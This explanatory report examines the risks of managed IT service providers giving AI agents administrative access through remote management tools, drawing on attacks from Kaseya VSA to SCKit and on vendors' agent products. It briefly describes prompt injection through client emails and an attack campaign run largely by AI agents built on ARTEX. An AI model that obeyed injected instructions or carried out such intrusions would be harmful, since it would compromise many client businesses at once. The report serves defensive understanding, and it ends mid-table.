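# Risks of giving AI agents administrative access through managed IT service providers

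## How a managed service provider reaches its clients' computers

A managed service provider (MSP) is a company that runs other organisations' IT for a fee, usually for many small businesses. Its technicians rarely visit clients and mostly work over the internet, using software that has administrator rights on the clients' computers. One provider may manage hundreds or thousands of computers in dozens of unrelated firms. Since 2026, the main vendors of this software have been connecting AI agents to it, so that a language model can read a support request and, in some products, act on it. Much of the risk comes from the broad access the software had long before agents were added.

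### Providers and their clients

There is no single agreed definition of an MSP. Frontier Economics' *Managed Service Providers Market Study* (2025), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned, uses four criteria: one organisation provides the service to another; the service relies on network and information systems; it consists of continuing support, administration or monitoring of IT; and it involves a connection or other access to the customer's systems. The last criterion separates an MSP, which has standing access to its customers' systems, from a shop that repairs laptops over the counter.

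Small firms buy this service largely because they have no one on staff to do the work. For DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), interviewers asked each organisation for the person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses, which have fewer than ten staff, that person held a specific IT role in 3% of cases and was far more often the owner or chief executive. In small businesses, it was most often a general office manager. Price also matters. Kaseya, which sells software to managed service providers, surveyed them for its *2026 State of the MSP report* (2026). Of the 1,061 that answered, 55% said their typical client spends less than $25,000 a year on managed services. That would not pay for a full-time technician in North America, where three-quarters of the respondents are.

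The number of small firms that use an MSP is less certain. The *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) developed with vendors and providers, cites a 2022 estimate that about 90% of American small and medium-sized businesses rely on one. British figures are lower, but they cover only external cyber security providers. DSIT and the Home Office found that 44% of micro, 64% of small and 70% of medium businesses had one. Some of those providers will be security specialists rather than MSPs, and the count will have missed some MSPs because their clients think of them simply as "the IT people".

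Most providers are small businesses themselves. Frontier Economics counted 12,867 active in the UK in March 2025. Of those it could sort by size, 65% were micro firms and another 24% had fewer than 50 staff. The 321 large companies earned 86% of the revenue, but that figure is probably too high, since the researchers had revenue data for only 12% of companies and the smallest firms are often exempt from publishing it. Large companies' share of jobs, about 52%, is a more reliable measure of how concentrated the industry is.

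Two software vendors' surveys from November 2025 indicate how many computers and clients a provider manages. Kaseya found that about two-thirds of providers managed between 101 and 3,000 endpoints (managed computers such as laptops and servers), and 18% managed more. ScalePad's *2026 MSP Trends Report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,100 North American providers, found that 31% had 21 to 50 clients, 24% had 51 to 100, and 30% had more than 100. A provider with about 25 employees, just over 50 clients and 500 to 1,000 endpoints would be near the middle of the two samples. Both samples probably lean towards larger firms, since 31% of respondents in each had ten employees or fewer, compared with the 65% of British providers that have fewer than ten.

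The clients are smaller still. Days after criminals used its product to spread ransomware, Kaseya (2021) said the businesses at the end of the chain typically had fewer than 30 employees, and gave dentists' offices, small accounting offices and local restaurants as examples. It estimated that its own customers managed between 800,000 and 1,000,000 such businesses. A trade poll suggests slightly larger firms. In *Who Is Your Most Profitable Managed Client?*, MSP Success asked more than 200 providers which size of client earned them the most, and 63.4% chose 11 to 50 employees. Because the poll measured profit, it is weak evidence of the typical client's size, but it suggests which clients providers seek.

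### The systems a provider works through

Managed service providers reach their clients' computers mainly through a remote monitoring and management (RMM) tool, software that lets them watch, patch and run commands on those computers. Technicians work at a console, which is a central server or web page. The provider installs a small endpoint program on each computer, and this program connects out to the console much as a browser connects to a website. The client's firewall therefore doesn't need a special opening for incoming connections, and the computer can be in an office, a home or a hotel. The endpoint program reports free disk space, missing updates and failed services to the console and receives commands from it.

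CISA's definition of RMM software covers monitoring and also "remote unattended administration functions", including changes to an endpoint's security configuration, installed applications and local accounts. Unattended means nobody has to be at the machine or click to agree. The console groups endpoints by client, and a technician with sufficient rights can send a command to one computer, to all of one client's computers, or to every computer in the console. Providers depend on this because 25 people cannot patch 800 computers one at a time and still handle support calls.

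A remote access tool shows the technician the endpoint's screen and sends the technician's keystrokes and mouse movements to the endpoint. Sometimes the employee has to accept the session first, but often no one has to. CISA notes that such software can also grant "unattended, possibly transparent, administrative control", where "transparent" means that a person at the machine may notice nothing. Many RMM products include a remote access tool, so one login gives access to both.

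The ticketing system is the provider's record of support requests. The industry calls it PSA, for professional services automation, because the same product usually also keeps contracts, technicians' hours and invoices. A client's employee can request support by web form or telephone, and an alert from the RMM tool can open a ticket automatically. Very commonly, someone emails the support address and the system turns the email into a ticket. Whatever the sender typed becomes part of the record that technicians work from.

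The provider also keeps documentation on each client, because technicians cannot remember the details of every office's setup. It includes network diagrams, licence keys, the make and address of each printer, and notes such as a warning not to update the accounting package in January. The administrator passwords for clients' routers, servers and online services are stored in the same place, unless the provider keeps them in a separate vault. Permission to read a password there is in effect permission to use the system it opens, unless that system requires a second login check.

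Much of what an office worker uses, including email, shared files and user accounts, is now in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace rather than on an endpoint, and providers hold administrator rights there too. In Kaseya's survey, 67% of providers offered cloud and hosting services, a category that includes managing those two products, and 55% offered identity and access management, which covers logins, passwords and second factors. Under Microsoft's scheme, called granular delegated admin privileges, the client approves a set of administrator roles for a fixed period. The provider's technicians use those roles while signed in with the provider's own accounts, so they need no password from the client. Some roles only allow reading settings, while others let the holder create accounts, reset passwords or change who may sign in and from where.

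### Why the endpoint program can do almost anything

An ordinary user account on a well-run office computer cannot install software for everyone, switch off the antivirus program or replace system files. Those limits protect the machine from users' mistakes and from malicious programs they open. They would also stop an RMM tool from doing its job, because patching means replacing system files and often happens at night, when nobody is logged in to type an administrator's password.

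Vendors solve this by installing the endpoint program as a background service that starts with the computer and runs under the operating system's most powerful account. This is normally Local System on Windows and root on macOS and Linux. A program running as Local System can read and change nearly everything on the machine, including every user's account and files. Commands sent through the endpoint program normally run with the same rights unless the technician or the product selects lesser ones.

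The endpoint program can also check that a command comes from its own console, but it cannot judge whether the command is sensible. The console's login and permission settings determine whether the person using it may send the command, and those checks happen before the command reaches the endpoint. The security company Sophos (2021) wrote that the server for VSA, Kaseya's RMM product, is highly trusted on customers' devices, and that any computer attached to it will carry out whatever task it requests "without question". This design is deliberate, because the provider could not repair a computer remotely if the computer refused the console's commands. Nearly all the protection therefore has to be at the console, in the rules on who may log in and which clients, endpoints and actions each login covers.

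### One request, from ticket to command

Suppose a receptionist at a dental practice with twelve staff cannot print. She emails the provider's support address, which accepts outside mail, so she needs no permission in any of the provider's systems. At this point, only her mailbox identifies her. The ticketing system matches her email address to the practice's record and opens a ticket under the practice's name.

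When an employee of a client reports a printer problem, a technician signs in to the ticketing system with his own account, which lets him read and update tickets, very often for all of the provider's clients. The ticket shows who reported the problem and what is wrong. To identify the printer, he opens the documentation store, also with his own account, which has permission to read the client's records. These list the printer's model and network address. They may also include the password for the client's router, which he does not need for this job.

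Next he signs in to the RMM console with his account and a code from his phone. His role lets him run commands on the practice's endpoints. He selects the receptionist's computer and sees that the print spooler, the Windows service that queues documents for the printer, has stopped. He enters a command to restart it. The console sends the command over the open connection, and the endpoint program runs it as Local System.

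The service is therefore restarted under a different identity from the technician's. The technician has no account on the receptionist's computer and doesn't need one, and the receptionist's own rights on it don't matter either. The computer's log will typically show that Local System restarted the service. To find out which technician requested the restart, someone would have to check the console's log, which the provider keeps.

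If the restart fails, the technician may ask to see the receptionist's screen. She accepts a remote access session, so this time she knows he is connected, and he reinstalls the printer's driver, which usually requires administrator rights. He then adds a note to the ticket, records ten minutes of his time and closes it. This is all routine, but the technician's logins gave him far more access than the restart needed, which was permission to restart one service on one computer, once.

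### AI agents, and what the word "agent" means here

RMM vendors have long called the endpoint program an "agent". An instruction in an RMM manual to deploy the agent to every computer refers to that program, which contains no AI. Vendors now use both senses of the word side by side in their own material. Here, "agent" always means an AI agent, and the vendors' older agent is always called the endpoint program.

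An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools in pursuit of a task. A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer surrounds it with an ordinary program that gives it a task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs, such as the name of a computer. The work then goes round in a loop:

1. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far.
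2. It chooses a tool and writes out a request to use it.
3. The surrounding program carries out the request.
4. The program adds the result to the text in front of the model, which reads it and chooses again.

The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished, when the program reaches a limit, or when a person steps in. Given the receptionist's ticket, an agent might look up her computer, check the spooler, request a restart, receive confirmation that it succeeded, and draft a reply to her. At each step, the surrounding program acts with some credential, often an API token, which is a secret string that gives a program a fixed set of rights in a system. The model can request any action, but the credential's rights and any checks around it determine which requests succeed.

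The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI models read data from other software and call its functions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted to connect a model to a ticketing system generally wrote a connector for that pair. With MCP, the ticketing vendor can publish one list of functions in a common format, and any compatible AI application can use it. The standard makes connections easier to build but does not by itself determine how much access they grant.

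The operator's instructions and the material an agent fetches, such as emails and web pages, both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably keep the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in that material, and the model may follow them instead of its operator's. A technician who found a line in a receptionist's email telling him to do something to another client's server would phone someone to check, but an agent may take the line as part of its job.

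Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the rights its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Fixing the stopped spooler, for example, would require only permission to restart one service on one computer for a few minutes. The endpoint program cannot follow this rule very closely, because its task is to do whatever maintenance the computer may need. Providers can instead apply the rule to the rights that a technician's login or an agent's token has in the console.

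## Attacks that spread through remote management tools

An endpoint program carries out whatever instructions its console sends, so an attacker who takes over a provider's console can run software on every client's computers at once. Criminals have done this since at least 2019. In July 2021 they took over fewer than 60 organisations' consoles and reached as many as 1,500 businesses. At least four attacks between September and November 2026 targeted software that providers depend on. In one of them, the attackers planted their own remote access program on 288 computers in about 90 minutes. Investigators have not traced any of these attacks to a provider's AI agent, but the attackers used the kind of access that providers are now giving to agents.

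### Hijacked consoles and planted copies

Criminals misuse remote management software in two ways. They may hijack a console that a provider already uses, which gives them its connections to all of that provider's clients. Or they may use a fake invoice or party invitation to trick an office worker into installing a genuine remote access product that connects to a console the criminals control. Security software often allows the product because a known vendor signed it and thousands of firms use it legitimately. This second method does not involve a provider, and the damage usually starts with one computer at one firm.

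Statistics on "RMM abuse" tend to combine planted copies of the tools with hijacked provider consoles. Huntress, a security company that monitors small firms' computers largely on behalf of their providers, has reported a 277% rise in such abuse. Planted copies could account for most of that increase, because they take little effort to use and need no software flaw, so the figure does not show that attackers are taking over nearly four times as many providers. A count of incidents also gives the same weight to a planted copy on one receptionist's laptop as to a hijacked console that controls 800 endpoints. Hijacked consoles are the better guide to what an AI agent could do, since an agent that works for a provider acts through the provider's own systems.

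### Kaseya VSA, July 2021

On Friday 2 July 2021, as American offices closed for the Independence Day weekend, criminals using the REvil group's ransomware attacked servers running VSA, Kaseya's RMM product. Kaseya's customers, mostly managed service providers, ran these servers on their own premises. A flaw in the server's login let the attackers in without a valid account. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group, had privately reported the flaw to Kaseya in April, and Kaseya was still preparing the fix when the attack began.

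The attackers then used each server to send out the ransomware disguised as a VSA update. The endpoint programs installed it because it came from their own console, so the attackers did not have to break into any client's computer, and nobody at the dentists' and accountants' offices that were clients clicked on anything. In its analysis of the attack, Sophos pointed to another weakness. Kaseya had providers exempt VSA's folders from antivirus scanning, and the ransomware arrived in one of those folders.

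Kaseya learned of the attack at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and, by its own account, shut off access to the software within an hour. It took down the VSA servers it hosted, although it had no sign that attackers had entered them, and told customers to switch off theirs. The shutdown stopped new commands from going out but did not help computers that the ransomware had already encrypted. It also meant that providers' technicians had to repair the damage without their main tool for nine days, until Kaseya released a fix on 11 July.

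REvil asked for $70 million in bitcoin for a single key that would unlock every victim's files. Kaseya announced on 22 July that it had obtained a working key from a third party, and later said that it had paid no ransom. In September, the *Washington Post* reported that the FBI had withheld the key for almost three weeks while it planned an operation against the group.

Published counts of the victims differ, partly because they measure different things. Kaseya first said the attack had affected about 50 of its direct customers and 800 to 1,500 of the businesses they served, then revised those figures to fewer than 60 and fewer than 1,500. REvil, which had every reason to exaggerate, counted computers instead and claimed to have infected more than a million. A count of businesses can also understate the disruption. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop counts as one business, but it had to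 close most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier managed its tills through VSA.

People also drop qualifiers when they repeat figures. The Record's article on a later attack, *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*, gives 60 direct customers and around 1,500 businesses, but Kaseya had said "fewer than" for both. The 1,500 figure is Kaseya's own unaudited upper estimate. Kaseya had an interest in a low total and depended on its customers for information about their clients.

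### Other cases up to 2025

Similar attacks happened before and after the one on Kaseya's customers. In August 2019, attackers used one provider's remote access software to put ransomware on computers in 22 Texas local governments. In 2024, several groups exploited a flaw in ScreenConnect, a remote access tool common among providers, and many ransomware attacks on downstream firms followed.

Two attacks in 2025 spread from IT providers to their clients. In May, Sophos described an attack in which the attackers took control of a provider's installation of SimpleHelp, another RMM tool, collected information about several of the provider's clients and used the tool to spread DragonForce ransomware. Sophos believed, with medium confidence, that they got in through flaws that had been public since January. In September, a group using the Qilin ransomware broke into GJTec, a South Korean provider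 that served asset management firms. The security company Bitdefender later linked 28 victims to the campaign, nearly all of them in finance. Those victims shared a provider, but it is less clear which of its systems the attackers used to reach them, so the Korean case is weaker evidence about RMM tools than the SimpleHelp case.

Attackers also target the vendors of these tools. CRN's *ConnectWise Confirms ScreenConnect Cyberattack, Says Systems Now Secure* reports that in 2025 intruders breached the cloud systems where ConnectWise, the maker of ScreenConnect, hosts the product for its customers. ConnectWise suspected a state-backed group and said that the attack affected "a very small number" of customers. A provider that lets its vendor host the console has to trust the vendor's security as well as its own.

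### ScreenConnect: from the client's computer to the technician's

In September 2026, Huntress found unauthorised copies of ScreenConnect on computers belonging to unrelated customers. The pattern looked like the work of a worm, malicious software that spreads from one machine to the next, according to Huntress' *Rogue ScreenConnect Installations Across Unrelated Hosts Suggest Worm-Like Activity*.

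That month ConnectWise also released an update for CVE-2026-84869, a flaw in the way ScreenConnect transfers files, which has a severity rating of 9.9 out of 10. CISA warned in September that attackers were already exploiting it. Huntress' *CVE-2026-84869 in ScreenConnect Exploited to Run Malicious Files on MSP Technician Accounts* confirmed that the targets included providers' technicians.

This flaw reverses the usual direction of attack, because a technician who connected to an infected client computer could end up with the attacker's file running on his own machine. Technicians routinely connect to malfunctioning computers, so an attacker who controls one poorly protected machine at a small client may only have to wait for a support call. The technician's computer is far more valuable to the attacker, because the technician may be signed in to the consoles that reach every other client.

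### SCKit and the RMM+ add-on

In a larger ScreenConnect attack on 11 November, an intruder with access to several cloud-hosted ScreenConnect consoles used them to push commands to groups of endpoints. Huntress counted at least 288 computers reached in 48 organisations, according to *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026). The intruder reached about a third of them in the first ten minutes and all of them within about 90 minutes.

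The attackers' toolkit, named SCKit in Huntress' *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays*, stopped the genuine ScreenConnect program on each computer and replaced it with a copy that the attackers controlled. The copy reused parts of the real program, so the computer looked normal. SCKit therefore combined both kinds of abuse. The attackers used hijacked consoles to install the copies, and no longer needed the consoles once the copies were running.

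The commands went through RMM+, an add-on for ScreenConnect from an independent developer. Providers install it to automate work. Its API lets other software run commands on endpoints without a technician at the console. According to Huntress, the add-on "bypasses ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles, and MFA" (multi-factor authentication). It checks one shared key instead. In two versions the key was blank by default, so an empty value could pass the check if the provider had never set a key. Most of the installations that Huntress reviewed looked legitimate, "usually added for a project and left in place".

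An AI agent that acts on clients' computers needs roughly this kind of connection, since it is also outside software that sends commands without a person at the console. RMM+ shows how dangerous such a connection can be when its key has none of the limits that apply to a technician. A provider could require a second factor from all 25 of its staff and still have a forgotten add-on that lets anyone with the key, or in some cases anyone without one, run commands.

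Over the first two days, investigators changed their view of how the attackers got in. A Huntress spokesperson initially said the company had no evidence of a new vulnerability and its data pointed to stolen credentials or hijacked technician sessions. ConnectWise at first listed five add-ons that might be involved, then narrowed the cause to RMM+ late on 11 November. It reported no sign of a break-in to its own infrastructure and no flaw in ScreenConnect itself. The next day, *Hackers Deploy Malware in Fresh ScreenConnect Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) described the cause as a vulnerability in the add-on that let attackers bypass ScreenConnect's authentication.

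Two researchers at the security company Blackpoint Cyber analyzed the toolkit and found that it exploited the September flaw, CVE-2026-84869. Their tests, which Greig (2026) reported in *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations*, confirmed that ConnectWise's existing update blocked that part of the attack. The findings about RMM+ and the September flaw may describe different stages of one attack. RMM+ would explain how commands got from the consoles to the endpoints, and the flaw would explain how an infected endpoint could threaten a technician. Neither fully explains how the intruder gained access to so many consoles. ConnectWise was still investigating the initial access on 12 November, and public accounts since then have not established how it happened.

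It is also unclear how far SCKit spread by itself. The toolkit contained code to steal a technician's session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser signed in, and use it to reach other customers' systems. Huntress said those attempts had failed in every log it had recovered so far. But Greig reports that in several attacks an infected endpoint spread malware when a technician connected to it, and ConnectWise warned that technicians' workstations might be compromised. Patil and Jasmin's *SCKit abuses ScreenConnect to deploy remote access and target technician sessions* (2026), a Microsoft post published two days after the attack, treated this as a main feature of the campaign. The published evidence points much more strongly to attackers quickly pushing SCKit from hijacked consoles than to a worm that could keep spreading unaided.

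Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* reports 286 affected endpoints in 47 organisations and at least six compromised providers. The small difference probably reflects an earlier count. Huntress can count only computers that it monitors, so the true total may well be higher. ConnectWise found add-ons from the RMM+ family in about 400 customers' environments, but stressed that having one installed did not prove a compromise.

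ConnectWise disabled the add-ons in those 400 environments but had to ask customers who ran their own servers to act themselves. Since the attacker had reached all the known computers in about 90 minutes, the shutdown may have done more to prevent another wave than to interrupt the first. It also did not clean up the infected computers, where the planted copies had their own connection to the attacker. ConnectWise told customers that disabling add-ons and resetting passwords might not be enough, and someone had to examine the affected endpoints.

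### ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026

A month before SCKit, attackers had reached ConnectWise's customers without using an endpoint program. ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, copies the email and files that businesses keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. For Microsoft 365, the service needs access to each client's tenant, the separate area of Microsoft's cloud that holds one organisation's accounts and data. After an administrator approves the backup application once, it signs in with its own credential, and nobody has to enter a code.

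Attackers obtained the application's credentials and used them to sign in to clients' tenants. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group ran its own AI agents using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a team of agents carries out a break-in with little human help, from the first scan to the theft of data. In some tenants, the attackers surveyed the directory of users, changed applications' credentials so that they could return later, and altered groups and privileged roles. A backup service does not need to do most of this, which suggests that the application's permissions were wider than its job required.

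*Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in several cases across the group's wider campaign, the attackers had privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Most of the group's attempts failed. How much of the work the agents did alone is somewhat uncertain. Huntress' data fit Microsoft's account, but Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools steered by a human operator. Even with a human steering, this is a large change for defenders, because one operator can direct many attempts at once and the tools can run through weekends.

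Microsoft put the campaign's reach at over 2,250 tenants and its pace at 2,900 attempted logins a minute, the most quoted figure from its warning. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) places that rate in an earlier, unsuccessful part of the campaign. In the four days to 14 October, the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times, with a peak of 2,900 failures a minute, and turned to ConnectWise the next day. The rate therefore measures how fast the tools could try logins, not how fast the group compromised clients' tenants.

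The 2,250 figure is also not a count of victims. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group compromised, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data. ConnectWise could not supply the number either. Its chief technology officer, David Raissipour, explained in Kovar's *ConnectWise CTO* (2026) that the attackers could pose as the application and connect directly to a client's tenant, which ConnectWise cannot see into. Raissipour's similar figure, more than 2,300, is the number of providers that lost the backup service when ConnectWise shut it down.

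The shutdown on Saturday 17 October appears to have ended the attack, since ConnectWise saw no further malicious activity in the service after that day. The company replaced the service's keys and credentials, reviewed its code and required two-factor logins on every account, including a couple in a test environment that had lacked them. The service stayed closed until 28 October, partly because Microsoft had to register the application again under ConnectWise's name. Raissipour said that humans who review logs "cannot keep up with AI", which is a vendor's explanation of its own breach but is consistent with the three-hour figure.

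Every provider then had to find out whether its own clients were affected. Robert Cioffi's company, Progressive Computing in Yonkers, New York, had used SkyKick on only a couple of projects. His team still needed several hours on 16 October to confirm that neither the company nor its customers had been hit, as Burke (2026) recounts in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*. Huntress had told them that one client had a SkyKick product, but it was already disabled and was not the application involved. Old permissions like this are easy to forget, as providers had forgotten their copies of RMM+.

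### N-central, July to December 2026

On 31 July 2026, attackers used a flaw in N-central, N-able's remote management console, that gave them full control of an N-central server without logging in. The attackers got around N-able's initial patch. The company shipped an emergency fix on 2 August and had to ship another on 6 August. Also on 2 August, according to The Record, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-1175 began deploying a new kind of ransomware. Microsoft thought the group had probably got in through N-central but had not formally confirmed it.

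Nobody has published a count of the businesses affected. N-able said it had contacted a "limited number" of customers, and Huntress saw attackers move quickly across downstream computers in two incidents. Huntress also found that more than half of the N-central cloud servers it could reach among its partners still lacked the fixes, as did 28.6% of the self-hosted ones. It suggested that providers that could not otherwise reduce their exposure might have to turn N-central off, but warned that this meant "losing central visibility, patching, and remote access when they may be needed most".

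In September, N-able issued another patch, this one for a zero-day flaw (one that attackers know about, or that is public, before the vendor has a fix). *N-able issues patch for zero-day flaw* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers had alerted the company to unusual activity in an N-able environment that had only recently been patched.

On 9 November a researcher, Sean Bales, published what he described as 33 zero-day flaws in N-central, with working code to exploit them, without telling N-able beforehand. N-able took all of its hosted N-central servers offline that day and told customers who ran their own to keep them off until they had an update. By the next morning, attackers had already tried the published code on decoy servers that the security company watchTowr runs to observe them. According to Mascellino's *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* (2026), the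 fix that N-able released on 10 November covered seven catalogued flaws. It let providers use N-central again but temporarily switched off the built-in remote control, one of its main functions.

Bales defended publication by saying it "makes vendors safer by forcing them to fix problems as fast as possible". N-able's chief executive, John Pagliuca, replied that it gives attackers a head start. Later events support Pagliuca, at least on short-term harm. Within days, details and code appeared for another flaw, nicknamed 4EverAble2Shell, which gave an attacker without a login the highest rights on the server. Attackers began to use it within hours, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication*. Delgado's *N-central 4EverAble2Shell Exploited Hours After PoC* (2026) reports that they exploited fully patched servers too.

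N-able (2026) said it was prioritizing its fixes, and it released more on 16 and 21 November. CISA added 4EverAble2Shell to its list of exploited flaws on 18 November. Unconnected groups still kept attacking decoy servers on most days until 2 December, according to ThreatRoundup's *N-central's 4EverAble2Shell Drew a Crowd* (2026). Some groups installed cryptocurrency miners, and others searched for passwords and API keys. Decoys provide good evidence of how quickly attackers move, but they serve no real clients, and the number of businesses harmed in November remains unknown.

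These timings leave a provider very little time to respond. The attempts on 9 November began overnight, when most small providers have nobody on duty. The vendor could shut down the servers it hosted for customers, but customers who ran their own had to see the warning and shut them down themselves, as Kaseya's customers had five years earlier.

The main attacks compare as follows. The times measure different things, because investigators recorded different things.

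| Attack | Trusted access that attackers used | Reach | Time taken | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya VSA, July 2021 | Providers' own VSA consoles, whose updates endpoints installed automatically | Fewer than 60 direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses, by Kaseya's count | Hours, on one Friday | Kaseya shut its hosted servers and told customers to switch off theirs; a fix came nine days later |
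| N-central, July–August 2026 | Providers' N-central consoles | A "limited number" of N-able's customers; no public count of client firms | Two days from the first known attack to the first ransomware | A second emergency fix on 6 August, where providers installed it |
| ScreenConnect flaw CVE-2026-84869, September 2026 | A technician's session with a client's computer | Providers' technicians; no public total | No public figure | ConnectWise's September update, where providers installed it |
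| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026 | The backup application's standing permission in clients' Microsoft 365 tenants | More than 2,250 tenants reached; no public count of those compromised | Under three hours to privileged access in several cases across the wider campaign | ConnectWise shut the service down for 11 days and replaced its credentials |
| N-central, November 2026 | Providers' N-central consoles | Attacks seen on decoys and on fully patched servers; no public count of client firms | Overnight after the 9 November publication; hours for 4EverAble2Shell | N-able took hosted servers offline and released fixes on 10, 16 and 21 November |
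| SCKit, November 2026 | The RMM+ add-on, which let outside software run commands with one shared key | At least 288 endpoints in 48 organisations | A third in 10 minutes, all in about 90 | ConnectWise disabled the add-on for about 400 customers; infected computers still needed cleaning |

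## What AI agents do inside these tools

By December 2026, a managed service provider could buy an AI agent that sorts its tickets, one that resets the passwords of clients' employees, or a connection that lets an outside model such as Claude work with its console. Most of the functions vendors have documented involve reading data and suggesting fixes. Two products, ConnectWise's zofiQ and Atera's Robin, complete some kinds of requests without a technician checking each one. Vendors have announced more ambitious agents but have not yet released them.

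### Four grades of autonomy

The products differ mainly in how much they do before a person has to step in. When the receptionist's printer stops working, an agent that only reads and summarises looks up her ticket and her computer, and reports that the print spooler has stopped. An agent that proposes fixes also recommends a restart, but the technician carries it out. An agent that acts after approval prepares the restart command and waits for a person to approve it. An agent that acts alone restarts the spooler and closes the ticket, and the technician may only find out later from the log.

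A person can approve a single action or a whole class of actions. A technician might look at a problem on the receptionist's computer and accept a restart. If a manager instead agrees in March that the agent may deal with every stopped print spooler, the manager has not looked at the cases that come up in June. A product that relies on this second kind of approval acts alone, even if the manager chose the class carefully.

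The risk also depends on what the agent can change. An agent that files tickets without approval is more autonomous than one that needs approval to run a script, but its mistakes usually do much less damage.

### Agents built into the platform

In January 2026, ConnectWise bought zofiQ, a Toronto company with about 15 employees. Inside the ticketing system, zofiQ's agents learn from past tickets and the provider's documentation. ConnectWise (2026) said when it announced the purchase that the agents handle routine triage, resolution and documentation. In April, ConnectWise (2026) announced an expansion into "autonomous service execution", with workflows that take a ticket from arrival to resolution and an Oversight Agent that monitors the other agents. Its examples of automated work were mostly clerical, such as sorting tickets and sending them to the right person.

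According to zofiQ's published set-up steps, a provider gives the software permission in stages. The software analyses the provider's old tickets, identifies how staff sort them and presents that process for approval. It then identifies the kinds of ticket it could handle from end to end and presents those for approval too. After that, the agents work "around the clock". The provider therefore approves kinds of work in advance, and zofiQ acts alone on the tickets those approvals cover.

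It is less clear how much zofiQ does on clients' computers. Its website advertises solving tickets through RMM tools, but ConnectWise said in January that zofiQ would be extended to ConnectWise's own RMM product "over time". CRN's *ConnectWise CEO On Buying Agentic AI Startup Zofiq* reports a plan to fine-tune the technology in the first half of 2026 and make it more widely available in the second. In June, ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, still saw autonomous operations as a longer-term aim, according to Fairfield's *ConnectWise Dismantles Asio To Build AI-Powered MSP Platform* (2026). The documents are good evidence that zofiQ changes tickets without a person checking each one, but weaker evidence that it often runs commands on endpoints.

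NinjaOne, another RMM vendor, puts tighter limits on its built-in agent, Katana AI. Katana reads a computer's data, history and alerts, and recommends what to do next. According to two November posts by NinjaOne, carried in Releasebot's *NinjaOne Release Notes* (2026), a technician must approve every script or fix before it runs, and Katana can see only what that technician can see. The posts also describe a "kill switch" that turns Katana off for the whole organisation.

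The second post covers ten "recipes", set procedures for common questions such as why a computer is misbehaving. In these recipes, Katana recommends scripts but never runs them, and it changes tickets only when the technician asks. Katana therefore mostly proposes actions and sometimes takes them after approval. NinjaOne announced Katana's launch in October, but the November posts still describe it as early access.

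Atera sells two agents with different degrees of autonomy. AI Copilot, which works for technicians, can run checks and commands on a computer once the technician confirms, and can write and run new scripts. According to Atera, it can also set up ticket automation rules, roles and alert thresholds. Atera's documentation is clear that Copilot needs confirmation to act on computers or change cloud services, but less clear about whether it needs confirmation to set up these rules, roles and thresholds, which stay in force after the conversation ends.

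Robin deals directly with clients' employees through email, Slack, Microsoft Teams or a web portal. It can reset passwords, install approved software, change a user's group memberships in Microsoft's directory and run scripts that the provider has marked as available to AI. It passes requests to a technician when necessary.

According to Atera's *AI assistant for end users*, an employee must enter a code sent by text message before Robin changes anything, unless a technician has already assigned the computer to that employee. The code helps establish who is asking, but nobody at the provider reviews Robin's actions, which are limited to a list the provider chose. Atera was early to offer agents that act without review. When it launched a similar product called IT Autopilot in May 2025, CRN's *Atera CEO On Autopilot Platform* described it as resolving simple problems "with no human oversight".

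Kaseya's main agents are still to come. In October 2025, Kaseya (2025) promised a "Digital Workforce" that would think and act "just like a top-tier technician would", with limited availability from spring 2026. The following April, Kaseya (2026) advertised a platform that "autonomously takes action", for example by triaging tickets. At a later European conference, Kaseya (2026) more cautiously previewed agents that would carry out tasks "with technician approval" and be generally available in 2027. In November, it also gave 2027 as the date for Agent Center, which will contain agents that Kaseya builds and tests itself. These announcements do not show how much of the platform was already acting alone in April.

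### Outside models connected by a technician

A provider can also connect an AI application it already uses, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to its console. The RMM vendor publishes an MCP server, a program that gives AI applications access to some of the console's functions, and a technician connects the application to it. The vendor chooses the functions, while the application's maker supplies the model and generally decides when the application asks the user for confirmation.

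In April 2026, N-able launched MCP servers for its two RMM products, N-central and N-sight, alongside N-zo, a built-in assistant that offers guidance (N-able, *N‑able Makes UEM AI-Native with MCP Server Launch*, 2026). The most detailed public account of what such a server can do is N-able's user guide, *N-central MCP Server* (25 May 2026). It labels each function, or tool, by whether it reads, creates, modifies or deletes something. It labels 84 tools in total, although the cover gives the number as 82.

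| Label | Number of tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 60 | List clients, computers, users, scheduled tasks and current problems |
| Create | 14 | Add a client or computer, open a ticket, define a user role, schedule a patching window |
| Modify | 9 | Change a patching window, a warranty record, a licence limit or a stored setting |
| Delete | 1 | Log out |

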